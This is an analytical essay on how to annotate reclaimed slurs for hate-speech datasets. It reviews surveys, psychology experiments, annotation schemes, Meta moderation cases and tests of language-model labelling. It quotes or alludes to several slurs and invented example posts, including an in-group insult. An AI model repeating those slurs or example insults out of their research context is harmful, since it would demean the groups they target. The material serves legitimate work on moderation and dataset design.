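For the question about legitimate use, respondents could tick "anyone", "no one" or any of six groups: LGBT+ people, LGBT+ activists, friends of LGBT+ people, their relatives, entertainers, and people in art and literature. The percentages in the paper work out to these numbers of people:

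| Who may use the words? | LGBT+ respondents | Cisgender and heterosexual respondents |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 9 | 17 |
| Only LGBT+ people | 16 | 12 |
| Anyone | 9 | 25 |
| More than one box ticked | 98 | 82 |

About 7% of the 132 LGBT+ respondents answered "no one". The paper gives the figure as 26.5%, but that is a share of the 34 who gave a single answer. A guideline that said LGBT+ Italians accept these uses would still be wrong about this small minority.

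All 98 LGBT+ respondents who ticked several boxes accepted the words within a restricted circle, typically LGBT+ people and close allies. Only 19 of them also accepted the words in entertainment or the arts. Marra and colleagues take the answers as evidence that outsiders can sometimes reclaim slurs, a point philosophers dispute. That is probably right, but they don't give a count for each box, and someone who ticked "LGBT+ people" and "LGBT+ activists" may not have been thinking of outsiders.

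In the comments, respondents added conditions that none of the boxes covered. One LGBT+ respondent would limit the words to people who have accepted themselves and don't project their shame onto others. Another would limit them to personal settings, or to people the speaker has discussed the subject with.

Age was less clearly related to respondents' answers than group was. Respondents aged 55 and over were more likely to say they had never heard reclaimed language. The association with age was statistically significant for hearing such language (p = 0.018) but not for using it (p = 0.307). The LGBT+ respondents were also younger, with almost 80% of them between 25 and 44, so some of the apparent effect of age may be an effect of group. The abstract also describes younger people as more accepting, but the paper reports no test of whether age was associated with answers to the question about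 legitimacy.

The survey has other limits. The researchers shared the questionnaire through their academic and personal networks, and 64.5% of respondents lived in northern Italy. Most of the slurs in the paper's printed sentences target gay men, yet only 33 respondents called themselves gay. The rest of the LGBT+ group were mostly bisexual, and more than half were cisgender women. The question also asked about "such words" as a group, so the answers can't show whether one slur is more acceptable than another.

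The questionnaire may even have influenced people's answers. It defined reclamation as using derogatory terms to express one's own identity, and one respondent quoted that definition as the reason only LGBT+ people could do it. Marra and colleagues say the results are too preliminary for complete guidelines. I would trust the survey as evidence that Italians disagree and of roughly what they disagree about, but I would not apply its percentages to the whole country.

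### What people want from a reclaimed word

Disagreement about who may use a word often comes from disagreement about what reclaiming it is for. In *A Queer Revolution*, Brontsema (2004) distinguishes three aims. Value reversal turns an insult into a term of pride, as some feminists have tried to do with the c-word. Neutralisation makes a word so ordinary that it carries neither shame nor pride. Stigma exploitation keeps the word's stigma and uses it to confront others, as when people who call themselves queer force others to think about who counts as normal and why.

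Opponents of reclamation agree with the stigma exploiters that the word will always carry its history of abuse, but conclude that nobody should use it. Brontsema finds that this dispute over "queer" tends to divide generations. Many opponents remember people shouting the word at them, while many younger supporters have never been its target.

People with these different aims would judge the same text differently. If a television listing used "queer" as a breezy synonym for "gay", someone who wanted the word neutralised would call that a success, but someone who wanted it to challenge ideas of normality would feel that television had adopted the word without its purpose. A guideline that defined reclaimed uses as "positive" would exclude an angry chant that depends on the word's power to offend.

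Individual speakers may have more modest motives. *Development and validation of the Motivation for Language Reclamation Scale (MLRS)* describes three among gay people in Poland: regaining control, being funny and strengthening ties within the community. The researchers checked this three-part structure in samples of 362 and 141 people. Humour isn't among the aims Brontsema identifies, so annotators told to look only for politics or pride would miss many jokes.

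### The n-word and its two spellings

The linguist Geneva Smitherman listed seven meanings that Black speakers give to the n-word when it ends in "-a". In Brontsema's condensed version, it can mean a close friend, someone who is culturally Black, any Black person, a Black woman's male partner, or a fearless and unconventional Black man. It can also be an insult, much as it is when outsiders use it, or refer to any cool person with deep roots in hip hop.

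A yes-or-no field for "reclaimed" fits this list badly. The word is affectionate when used for a close friend but may be only descriptive when used for Black people in general. In its hip-hop meaning, the word doesn't seem to require that the person it refers to be Black.

The sociolinguist Jacquelyn Rahman traces another meaning of the word to enslaved Africans, who used it for themselves and their companions in the struggle to survive (University of Calgary, 2017). Jay-Z draws on this meaning in "Holy Grail" when he uses the word for himself while telling himself that he is still alive. An annotator who didn't know the history could easily mistake the line for self-contempt.

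According to Popa-Wyatt's summary, Rahman traces the "-a" ending to pronunciation in African American English, where a word's unstressed final syllable can lose its "r" and end in a weak vowel. If pronunciation fully explains the ending, the spelling reflects an accent, and a speaker with that accent would pronounce an insult the same way. But the spelling has also become a convention. The rap group N.W.A. used it in their name, and Popa-Wyatt thinks the separate form helped to make the friendly use possible, though she leaves open whether the two forms are different words. Annotators can therefore treat the "-a" spelling as a clue to a friendly meaning, but Smitherman's list shows why they can't treat it as a rule.

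Some in-group uses of slurs are neither hostile nor attempts at reclamation. Zeman (2025), in *The harms of non-derogatory uses of slurs and the Potential Normalization Argument*, describes Roma people in Romania who refer to themselves by the slur that others use against them. Some don't speak Romani and have had little choice of another word. If a guideline offers only the labels "derogatory" and "reclaimed", annotators have no accurate label for this use.

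### Does self-labelling work?

*The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (Galinsky, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reports ten experiments on whether calling oneself a slur weakens it. The theory of assigned roles draws on these experiments. In the first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, volunteers thought of a slur against their own group. Half then recalled a time when the group had power, and half a time when it was powerless. Those who recalled power were more willing to apply the slur to themselves. Another experiment found that the group's power, not the individual's own, made the difference. Later experiments found that people judged a slur less negatively after someone had used it as a self-label, apparently because the self-labeller seemed more powerful.

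This is decent evidence that self-labelling can soften a word. It is weaker evidence of any community's norms, because the volunteers in the first experiment came from many groups, including white people, and only reported how willing they would be to label themselves.

In *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets*, Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues (2023) asked 99 gay men to recall using a homophobic slur for themselves, being called it by another gay man, and being called it by a heterosexual man. On a scale from 1 to 7, the men rated the slur's negativity at 6.3 when it came from the heterosexual man, 4.0 when it came from the gay man and 3.6 when they used it themselves. They also felt more powerful when the speaker was gay than when he was heterosexual. A study of 158 gay men who each recalled one occasion gave similar results.

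The speaker's group clearly matters here, but 4.0 is the middle of the scale, so it doesn't indicate enthusiasm. The researchers classified the 99 men's descriptions and counted about a quarter of the incidents with another gay speaker as blatant stigmatisation. The sample probably also leans towards men who are used to reclaimed slurs, because 340 people opened the study and the researchers turned away 235 of them for lacking the required experiences.

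### People who overhear

Bianchi's participants took part in the exchanges they recalled, but public posts also reach strangers. In *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires*, Puchała, Bilewicz and Świderska (2026) tested how overhearing a slur affects them. Petrova (2026) describes the three experiments in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*.

In the first, 489 heterosexual Polish adults thought they were evaluating software that cleans up recordings of crowded places. Some heard neutral statements about gay people. Others heard clips with an anti-gay slur. The researchers told half of these listeners that the clips came from a pride parade and the other half that they came from an unspecified public gathering. Everyone then rated new recordings of ordinary anti-gay hate speech.

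Conservative and moderate listeners who had heard the "pride" clips found the hate speech less offensive than those who had heard neutral clips. This desensitisation made them less accepting of gay people, for instance as neighbours or relatives. The effect wasn't statistically significant among liberals. A second experiment, with 242 conservatives, again found desensitisation.

The third experiment involved 181 gay people. Their mood fell about as much after the "pride" clips as after the clips from the unspecified gathering, and software that analysed their facial expressions detected similar levels of negative emotion. Hearing the slur in a pride setting didn't protect them from the hate speech that followed. But neither kind of clip increased their internalised homophobia or reduced their sense of power.

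A defender of reclamation can reply that a pride parade is only a location. The listeners didn't know the speakers or their relationships, and a hostile onlooker can also shout a slur at a parade. The experiments show that naming a friendly setting doesn't make a slur harmless to overhear, but they don't show how listeners would react to obvious banter between friends. Hostile rhetoric about LGBT people is also common in Poland, and listeners elsewhere may react differently.

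Still, missing context probably doesn't cause all the harm. *Don't you know that you're toxic?*, a 2025 conference talk on how people process reclaimed slurs, concludes that reclamation greatly weakens the insult but doesn't remove it completely.

### The normalisation argument

Alba Moreno Zurita and Eduardo Pérez-Navarro have a more general reason for caution. They call a context controlled if speakers know their audience well enough to predict how it will take their words. Zeman reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

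1. Making derogation seem normal leads to harm.
2. Using a slur in an uncontrolled context is very apt to make derogation seem normal.
3. Using one in a controlled context can do so too.
4. Therefore, every use of a slur is potentially harmful.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Moreno Zurita and Pérez-Navarro imagine progressive friends who use a slur among themselves to mock bigots. Nobody in the room is insulted, but with repetition the word stops feeling forbidden, and one of the friends may eventually say it in front of strangers. The Polish experiments lend some support to the general worry, since hearing a slur dulled some listeners' reactions, although those listeners did not know the speakers.

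The argument's proponents think that each use does some moral harm and that speakers are responsible for deciding whether the benefits outweigh it. They don't want a ban, and the argument doesn't support one. Zeman replies that reclamation itself works by normalisation, because it replaces a normal insulting use with a normal harmless one. He also doubts it is fair to demand that the Roma speaker who has no other word make this calculation, especially when the demand comes from outside the group.

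One could answer that people sometimes ought to weigh consequences even if they usually don't. Zeman accepts this, but thinks other members of the group may be better placed to ask them to do so. Moreno Zurita herself later wrote that she felt uncomfortable applying the argument to reclaimed uses, and that any bad consequences would always be justified there. Zeman thinks this concedes too much, because it exempts many of the disputed uses.

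The argument gives guideline writers a reason to record possible effects on bystanders, but it is a poor reason to label the friends' joke as hate speech, since even Moreno Zurita and Pérez-Navarro regard the joke as non-derogatory.

### What to give the guideline writer

Any account of a community's norms will go out of date. According to the history Brontsema draws on, many masculine homosexual men in New York in the 1910s and 1920s called themselves "queer", partly to distinguish themselves from effeminate "fairies". By the Second World War, younger men preferred "gay" and considered "queer" an insult. Activists took up "queer" again in 1990, and Brontsema suspects that this also revived the insult among young people who had barely known the word.

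The linguist Spears recalls that before the civil rights movement, "Black" was the worst thing anyone could call an African American. In 1966 Stokely Carmichael called for it to replace "Negro", and it later became an ordinary neutral term.

So the findings need a date as well as a list of words. An entry based on the Italian survey might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Terms | Common Italian slurs for gay men, with the feminine form listed separately |
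| Accepted speakers | LGBT+ people, and often close allies |
| Accepted settings | Private circles; for a minority, also entertainment and the arts |
| Known disputes | Some LGBT+ people accept no one's use and some accept anyone's; linguists disagree about the feminine form |
| Evidence | 279 volunteers, mostly in northern Italy; published in 2026 |
| Check again | 2028, or earlier if a campaign or public controversy changes how people use a word |

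The two-year interval is a judgment call. "Queer" took a couple of decades to become an insult among the men who had used it for themselves, but the f-word lost its casual acceptability in American entertainment in about a decade. A survey is also somewhat old by the time it appears. The developer should keep the expired entry, because posts and labels from 2026 may still be in the training data long after the norms have changed.

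## Writing the categories and the guideline

A guideline writer can learn from a usage entry that many LGBT+ Italians accept a slur among friends and that a few don't accept it from anyone. To turn this into instructions for labelling a single post, the writer must first decide whether annotators should apply a rule or give their own opinion.

In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues named two kinds of annotation guideline, prescriptive and descriptive. A prescriptive guideline tells annotators to apply one stated rule, whatever they think of it, such as "Mark the post as reclaimed if the writer belongs to the group and shows no contempt for it." A descriptive guideline asks for their own view, with a question such as "Would this post bother you?"

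Two annotators can disagree about whether a post would bother them and both be correct, but if they disagree about how the rule applies, either one of them has misread something, the rule is vague, or the post doesn't contain enough information to apply it.

A prescriptive guideline can state a community's norm, so even an outsider can apply it, but its writer has to pick one norm. A rule that accepts only in-group uses overrides both the LGBT+ Italians who would let anyone use reclaimed slurs and those who would let no one use them. A descriptive guideline avoids this problem, but annotators' answers don't separate how they read a post from how they feel about it. If an annotator says the message about Sam's party would bother her, she may have imagined the straight neighbour writing it, or she may dislike the word no matter who uses it.

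Some guidelines accidentally mix prescriptive and descriptive instructions. "Mark the post as harmful if it is offensive to LGBT+ people" looks like a rule, but annotators have to decide which LGBT+ people count. A developer who then treats their disagreements as carelessness will throw away real differences of opinion. It is safer to ask prescriptive questions about what the writer is doing with the word and separate, descriptive questions about how the annotator reacts.

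### Four categories for 40,000 comments

In *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) wrote a detailed prescriptive scheme and applied it to about 40,000 Reddit comments containing the f-slur, the n-word or the t-slur. They took comments from forums supportive of the targeted groups, forums hostile to them and general forums, because a random sample would contain few reclaimed uses. Three of their four main categories come from the philosopher Christopher Hom, and they added the fourth, homonyms, after reading the comments.

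| Category | What it covers | Subcategories | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Uses that convey contempt for a person or group | Attribution (calling someone the slur), community focus, stand-alone use, sexualisation, self-deprecation | 20,531 |
| Appropriative | Uses by the targeted group for another purpose, in which the word loses its derogatory force | Reclamation | 553 |
| Non-derogatory, non-appropriative | Uses by anyone for another purpose, in which the word keeps its derogatory force | Counter-speech, direct quotation, discussion, recollection, sarcasm | 16,729 |
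| Homonym | Uses of the word in an unrelated, harmless sense | Homonym | 1,998 |

If a comment contained more than one slur, annotators labelled it by the most derogatory use. This cautious rule can hide reclamation. In the invented comment "He yelled the f-word at me, so this f-word blew him a kiss," the first use is a recollection and the second is reclaimed. Since only the recollection keeps its derogatory force, the whole comment would presumably be labelled a recollection.

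Two annotators labelled each of nearly 40,000 comments and agreed on 78% of them. The researchers settled the other 8,777 themselves. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.60. The researchers settled 9% of the comments finally labelled derogatory, but 68% (376 of 553) of those finally labelled appropriative, so both annotators recognised reclamation in only 177 comments. The overall kappa is respectable mostly because the annotators agreed on the other categories.

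Reclaimed uses were rarest for the n-word, at 0.16%, probably in large part because the researchers searched for the form ending in "-er" and its plural. That search would miss the "-a" form that Black speakers often use with each other.

Kurrek and colleagues found three likely causes of disagreement. Annotators confused comments about reclamation with reclamation itself. They also struggled with satire, particularly in a forum where transgender people parody transphobia by imitating it. And they often lacked context. The researchers relabelled 100 comments from the satirical forum that annotators had labelled derogatory, this time after reading the thread and the writer's history, and disagreed with the annotators on 44. This forum was unusually difficult, so 44% isn't an error rate for the whole dataset. But the result shows a weakness in the scheme. The appropriative category is only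 for members of the targeted group, and annotators usually couldn't tell who was a member.

The definitions also go too far in assuming that a reclaimed slur loses its derogatory force. The gay men in Bianchi and colleagues' study still found slurs from other gay men somewhat negative. An annotator who recognises a reclaimed use but finds it hurtful can't record both. The self-deprecation subcategory has a similar problem, because a gay man who jokes that he looks like an f-word may be ashamed or delighted, and annotators will label the joke derogatory or appropriative depending on which they hear.

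### One yes-or-no question

In *ReCLAIM Project*, Cuccarini, Draetta and colleagues (2024) asked annotators only whether the target word in each of their 1,742 Italian tweets was reclaimed. The guideline defined reclamation as use by members of the target group in a way that people generally consider inoffensive, and described friendly, political and artistic contexts.

The annotators labeled 168 tweets as reclaimed by majority vote and disagreed on 217. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.57. Almost a third of the disputed tweets contained the feminine form of a slur for gay men, a form that Italian linguists also disagree about.

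A yes-or-no question is quick to answer and gives developers a label they can train on immediately. MultiPRIDE, a later competition for classifiers, uses the same kind of question. The main problem is that "no" is ambiguous. The 17 search terms included "trans" and the Italian for "same sex", which are not slurs, so a "no" could mean that the tweet insulted someone, described someone neutrally, quoted a bigot or used an unrelated word.

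Even the "yes" category is a bit loose. The guideline's example of artistic reclamation is a tweet that quotes a lyric by the singer Lucio Dalla containing a slur for gay men. The tweet's writer remarks that people would have accused Dalla of homophobia if he had written the lyric in 2022. If anyone reclaimed the word, it was Dalla, not the person tweeting. Kurrek and colleagues would probably class the tweet's use of the word as a quotation or a discussion.

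Cuccarini and colleagues concluded that the binary label was too limiting and that a scale would probably work better. A scale would at least identify the borderline tweets. But an annotator might choose the middle because she doubts that the writer is gay, or because she knows he is gay and can't tell whether he is joking. Resolving these doubts requires different information, so a developer would do better to ask about them separately.

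### Homonyms and quotations

Annotators and classifiers make two mistakes so often that a guideline should address them before reclamation. One is to treat a harmless word as a slur because the two are spelled the same. The t-word is also short for a vehicle's transmission and for a transition in skateboarding, and it accounted for nearly 96% of the homonyms on Reddit. One of the Italian tweets announced a name-day party for someone called Checca, which is short for Francesca and is also a slur for gay men. Occasionally both senses matter, as when a transgender skateboarder on Reddit told friends it was ironic that they loved skating t-word.

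The other mistake is to blame people for words they are quoting. Someone who reports abuse often has to repeat it. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.889 to a Reddit user's account of a stranger calling them slurs, and 0.953 to a comment telling another user that the t-word is a slur.

A writer can quote a slur and still endorse what was said, as in "As my uncle always says, f-words ruin a good party." A guideline should therefore have annotators decide first whether the word refers to the group at all, then whether the writer is using the word or repeating someone else's, and, if repeating it, whether the writer endorses it. Annotators need to consider reclamation only when the writer uses the word in their own voice. They should also label each occurrence separately, since a single post can quote a slur and reclaim it.

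### Letting the community shape the questions

The dataset in Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues' *SLAyiNG* (2025) covers 695 terms of English queer slang, 108 of them potentially offensive. The researchers collected almost 198,000 sentences from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, and they plan to have annotators answer three questions about the ones they keep:

- How well does the slang definition fit the word here, from 1 to 5?
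- Is the author a member of the in-group? (Yes, no, implied, unclear, or no identity term in the sentence.)
- Is the sentence harmful? (0 for no, 0.5 for uncertain, 1 for yes.)

The first question covers homonyms and can also separate a compliment from an insult. For example, the c-word can be an adjective meaning "amazing" in queer slang, while the misogynistic insult is a noun. The second question is who the author actually is, whereas Dorn and colleagues had annotators imagine each kind of author in turn.

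The third question depends heavily on the second. The proposed guideline lists seven things that are harmful when an out-group member does them, including using a slur pejoratively and attacking a minority. Only two things are harmful no matter who does them: making another person reasonably fear injury, and defending an oppressive system such as sexism. If a lesbian uses a slur to humiliate another lesbian, her post seems to count as harmless unless it also does one of those two things. The sentences are at most 30 words long and come without context, so annotators will often have to answer "unclear" about the author and then guess whether the longer list applies.

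The scheme is still mostly untested. Three of the researchers reached an alpha of 0.88 on the definition question, but only for 25 sentences, and had not yet measured agreement on the other two. The researchers planned to recruit annotators from the queer community later to check a sample of the labels.

*First Ask Then Act (FATA)*, a 2025 workshop paper by Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, proposes involving the community much earlier. Researchers would start with focus groups, test what they learn in a larger survey, and only then collect posts and write the annotation scheme. The survey can include real posts, so it also serves as a large pilot annotation and shows which groups disagree.

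The Italian survey suggests one change to the ReCLAIM guideline, which restricts reclamation to members of the target group. Many LGBT+ respondents also accepted the words from close allies. It is less clear whether asking first produces better labels in general, because the paper is a proposal and has no dataset to compare with others. Ferrando and colleagues also admit that researchers may fill a focus group with people from their own circles, and that closed survey questions can oversimplify people's views.

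Blacksky, a social media community built by and for Black users, lets its members vote on new labels through a tool called the People's Assembly (Lauwerends, 2026, *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety*). Existing labels cover anti-Black harassment and digital misogynoir, which is hostility towards Black women. A recently added label covers Digital Blackface, in which non-Black people adopt Black identities online or use images of Black people to express themselves.

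Lauwerends doesn't mention a label for reclaimed slurs. Still, the Digital Blackface label could apply to an outsider who poses as Black to use the n-word, a case the academic schemes have no category for. Voting has its own drawback, since members who lose a vote have to accept the majority's categories.

### Meta's rule and its exceptions

Platforms also write guidelines, and their moderators apply them to far more posts than any research team could. As of 25 October 2026, Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy bans content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". Meta makes exceptions for slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way" and for slurs repeated to condemn or report on them. The speaker's intention must be clear, or Meta "may remove content". Banter can fail this requirement because friends rarely state that they mean a slur in a friendly way.

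Even people who do explain themselves can lose their posts. The Oversight Board is an independent body that can overturn Meta's moderation decisions. Its *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arabic culture. The account had posted pictures of Arabic slurs for effeminate men, with a caption explaining that the writer didn't condone the words and wanted to reclaim their power. Moderators fluent in Arabic reviewed the post five times. One took no action and one restored it, but the other three found that it broke the rules, so a majority vote would have taken it down.

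Meta couldn't explain the errors because it didn't require moderators to record their reasons. They may not have read the caption, or they may have thought that a list of slurs discussed the words rather than reclaimed them. Meta allows both, and the Oversight Board found that both exceptions applied. A one-line reason from each moderator would have shown whether the guidance or the review tool needed fixing. The guidance was also in English, so the Board recommended translating it into the Arabic dialects the moderators used.

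Meta keeps separate lists of slurs for different markets, each a combination of country and language. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta removed one of the words from its general Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb. A list can also go out of date. The Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) is about "tugeges", which Meta listed in January 2024 as an insult to Kikuyu people. By the time Meta's software removed a comment containing it in early 2025, many Kenyans used the word for anyone blindly loyal to a politician. Meta took it off the list after the Board asked about it.

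Later decisions involve similar mistakes with reclaimed words. The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation* reports that when a protest poem from Argentina ran across several images, moderators assessed only the image that contained slurs. Meta also removed part of a Brazilian post celebrating older lesbian couples. The Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, from April 2026, notes that the removed image didn't contain a slur. The word was in two other images in the post.

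The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (16 June 2026) covers five wrongly removed posts. In one, a Greek drag queen describes herself with a slur for gay men. Another is a Hindi video about Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary whose name contains a word that people have used as a caste slur. In a third, a Facebook user in Ecuador affectionately calls a friend "my cholo", using a word that can demean Indigenous and mestizo people.

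The comment about "my cholo" fits the published exception poorly, because its writer was addressing someone else and a greeting is hard to describe as empowering. Meta's response, *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), gives a longer list of what the company allows, including slurs "deployed in a positive context". This reading is sensible, but the public policy still had the narrower wording four months later. A moderator who followed that wording literally could have removed the comment again.

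These cases can't show how often Meta gets reclaimed slurs wrong, because most are summary decisions, which cover only cases where Meta has already admitted a mistake. But they do show that Meta kept making the same mistakes for years after the Arabic decision. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish accuracy figures that are comparable across languages, but as of June Meta had not done so.

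### Guidelines for language models

Meta now plans to give more of this work to advanced AI models. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, see benefits in this but warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they call for regular audits. In 2026 the Board took public comments for an inquiry into moderation by language models. CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, raises the opposite danger in its October submission, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which is that people can use jokes and disclaimers to make hateful posts look harmless.

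Both concerns apply to reclaimed slurs. If a model treated a slur as reclaimed whenever the writer said "I'm reclaiming this word", bigots would soon learn to say it too. But a model that ignored such statements would repeat the Arabic moderators' error.

When a language model does the annotating, the guideline can go straight into the prompt, so its wording matters a great deal. Cuccarini and colleagues asked a Qwen model to find the reclaimed uses in their tweets, using four different prompts. Accuracy ranged from 55% with the vaguest prompt to 82% with the most specific, which listed all the target words. But only 168 of the 1,742 tweets were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time. Current models are far more capable than the one in this 2024 test, but with so few reclaimed uses, a high accuracy figure would still be misleading.

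### Why not ban the word for everyone?

After so many mistakes, a developer might reasonably want to drop the exceptions and label a slur as harmful no matter who uses it. This rule is at least consistent, since the decision on a post doesn't depend on which of five moderators reviews it. Annotators also find it much easier to agree that a word is present than that it is reclaimed, and users can learn the rule in a few seconds.

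A flat rule is also difficult to cheat, and it doesn't require anyone to say who they are. If in-group speakers get an exception, anyone can claim to be gay or Black. To check such claims, a platform would have to collect information about people's race or sexuality, which could endanger users in countries that punish homosexuality.

The Polish experiments suggest that a pride setting may not protect gay bystanders who overhear a slur. Organisations that the Oversight Board consulted warned that some audiences may still hear a slur whatever the speaker intends. Some members of the targeted groups would prefer that nobody used the word. Some slurs also have an especially grave history. In *South Africa Slurs* (2021), the Oversight Board upheld the removal of a post containing the k-word, citing the harm that the word does in a country still dealing with the legacy of apartheid.

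These arguments are serious, and they may well be decisive for a small forum with two volunteer moderators. But a flat rule still requires someone to decide which words are slurs, where and in what sense, and Meta got that wrong with "tugeges". If the rule lets people quote slurs when they report abuse, annotators have to interpret posts again, and if it doesn't, a victim's report gets the same label as the abuse.

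The errors also fall mostly on the same people. Forbidding every use of the f-slur takes away part of how a drag queen talks to her friends but barely affects a straight man.

As for impersonation, an exception doesn't have to rest only on who the speaker claims to be. Annotators can often see that a post expresses contempt for its target, and a claim to be gay wouldn't change that. Impostors are still a problem for words like the n-word, because an outsider's friendly use may be offensive in itself.

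The argument about bystanders is harder to answer, because overhearing a reclaimed slur can hurt people. But hurt and derogation call for different responses, which is another reason to record them separately. For example, a platform might let readers hide all posts containing a certain word without punishing the people who wrote them.

Developers can also wait until after annotation to decide whether to use a flat rule. If they record both the presence of a slur and how the writer used it, they can apply a flat rule later by ignoring the information about use. They would have to annotate everything again to add that information to a flat label.

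### Labelling four posts

Suppose that four gay men write the following posts, and that annotators see only the text:

1. **Self-description:** "Fifty today and still the loudest f-word in the choir."
2. **Quotation:** "A man in a van yelled 'f-word' at me this morning."
3. **Address to a friend:** "Happy birthday, you ridiculous f-word! See you at eight."
4. **In-group insult:** "F-words like you are why people hate the rest of us gays."

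Here is how annotators would probably label them with a yes-or-no question and with the Reddit taxonomy:

| Post | Is the slur reclaimed? | Category in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Yes | Appropriative, or derogatory if the annotator hears self-deprecation |
| Quotation | No | Non-derogatory, non-appropriative (recollection) |
| Address to a friend | Yes, if the annotator assumes a gay writer | Appropriative on the same assumption, otherwise derogatory |
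| In-group insult | No | Derogatory |

The yes-or-no question puts the man who was abused in the street in the same class as the man who is abusing someone. A classifier trained on these labels couldn't learn to tell them apart. The taxonomy does separate them, which would be enough for many purposes. But it doesn't show that the insult came from another gay man, which matters to anyone studying whether annotators excuse insiders too readily. It also doesn't show that annotators have to guess who wrote the birthday message. Two annotators could read its tone the same way and still choose opposite categories because they imagined different writers.

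A record with several fields keeps these things apart. The one below uses some of the facts that philosophers consider relevant, and adds whether the writer is repeating someone else's word and whom the word is applied to:

| Field | Self-description | Quotation | Address to a friend | In-group insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of the word | Gay man | Gay man | Gay man | Gay man |
| Used or repeated | Used | Repeated, not endorsed | Used | Used |
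| Applied to | The writer | The writer | The reader | The reader |
| Writer's group | In-group, implied | Unclear | Unclear | In-group, stated |
| Attitude to gay men | Proud | No contempt | Affectionate | Contempt for some |
| Relationship | Not relevant | Strangers | Apparently friends | Unclear |

Annotators could record the audience if they knew whether a post was public, and a developer could attach the dated entry on the community's norms. Each annotator would answer a descriptive question, such as "Would this post bother you?", in a separate field. An annotator could then record both that the choir joke expresses pride and that it bothers her.

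This record takes six answers per post where the yes-or-no question takes one, so the same budget pays for fewer posts, and annotators can disagree about every field. It also doesn't settle which posts are harmful. Someone still has to write a rule that turns the fields into a training label and decide how that rule treats insults between insiders. Extra fields also can't supply facts that aren't in the text. If the birthday message came from a man who had been harassing the reader for months, "affectionate" and "apparently friends" would both be wrong. But the record marks the writer's group as unclear, so the developer at least knows that this post needs more context before anyone trusts its label.

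## Telling annotators who is speaking

The birthday message with the f-word is banter if a gay friend sent it and may be abuse if a stranger did. A developer can present a post like this to annotators in four main ways.

The simplest option is to show annotators the text alone. This is cheap and matches what most classifiers receive, but annotators have to guess who the author is, and the label won't record their guess.

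The developer can also show annotators the thread or the writer's profile. A thread might show that the friend laughed and asked what to bring. Profiles are often less informative. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) describe a classifier they built for the MultiPRIDE competition, which supplied Italian and Spanish tweets with their writers' biographies. In one of the Spanish tweets, a man cheerfully says that he woke up gayer than usual, using a slur for gay men. His biography says only that he is an architect in Popayán, Colombia.

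Another option is to tell annotators the speaker's group, as in "a gay man wrote this". They then don't have to guess, but the developer has to know or estimate the group.

Finally, the developer can ask annotators for two verdicts, one assuming an in-group author and one assuming an out-group author. This requires no information about the real author, but it doubles the number of answers, and someone still has to decide which verdict applies to the post.

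### Hints about dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested how annotators label tweets when given an estimate of the speaker's group. They first examined two large sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, and in both, tweets in African American English were more likely to have labels such as "offensive" or "abusive". A classifier trained on one of the sets misclassified 46% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

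The researchers then had new crowdworkers label 1,351 of the tweets. One group saw only the text. A second group also saw the dialect a program had assigned to the tweet, and a third saw the text with the author's likely race, which was inferred from the dialect. The workers said whether anyone could find the tweet offensive. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. When workers said whether a tweet offended them personally, only showing the author's likely race made a statistically significant difference.

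So a few words about the author can change a label. It's less clear that the new labels were better, because the study had no separate judgments from speakers of the dialect to compare them with, and about three-quarters of the workers were white. The instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and the examples for the third group included a harmless tweet in which a Black writer used the n-word. Some workers may simply have followed this guidance. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues raise.

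*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a 2022 survey, warns that such priming can feed annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them. An annotator who associates Black men with aggression might find an angry tweet more threatening after learning that its author is probably Black. The estimate can also be wrong, since many African Americans don't write in the dialect and some people of other backgrounds do. Workers could tick a box if they thought the program was wrong, a sensible feature for any scheme that shows annotators a guess.

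### One post, two authors

Dorn and colleagues asked annotators for two judgments. Their dataset, QueerReclaimLex, is built from tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They selected uses of slurs that looked non-derogatory but that Detoxify rated highly toxic. Replacing the slur in each tweet with a blank gave them 109 templates. They then filled each blank with eight terms in turn, including "queer", the f-word and the t-word, so the tweet wishing for a queer coworker became eight different posts.

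Two of the six transgender and non-binary annotators marked each post as harmful (1), not harmful (0) or uncertain (0.5), both for an in-group author and for an out-group author. They judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author was in-group and 82.4% if the author was out-group.

Judgments also depended on how the author used the slur. Annotators were more lenient towards outsiders who quoted it, recalled an incident, discussed the word or defended someone against it. They were harsher on insiders who applied it to other people.

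The two annotators gave the same answer for 83% of posts with an in-group author and 69.5% of those with an out-group author. Dorn and colleagues report kappas of 0.80 and 0.60, which are higher than an ordinary kappa could be for the same answers. Two people with similar habits who choose among three options at random will agree at least about a third of the time, so 83% agreement gives a kappa of at most about 0.75, and 69.5% at most about 0.54. The researchers may have given partial credit for near misses such as 0 and 0.5, or calculated kappa on a different selection of posts.

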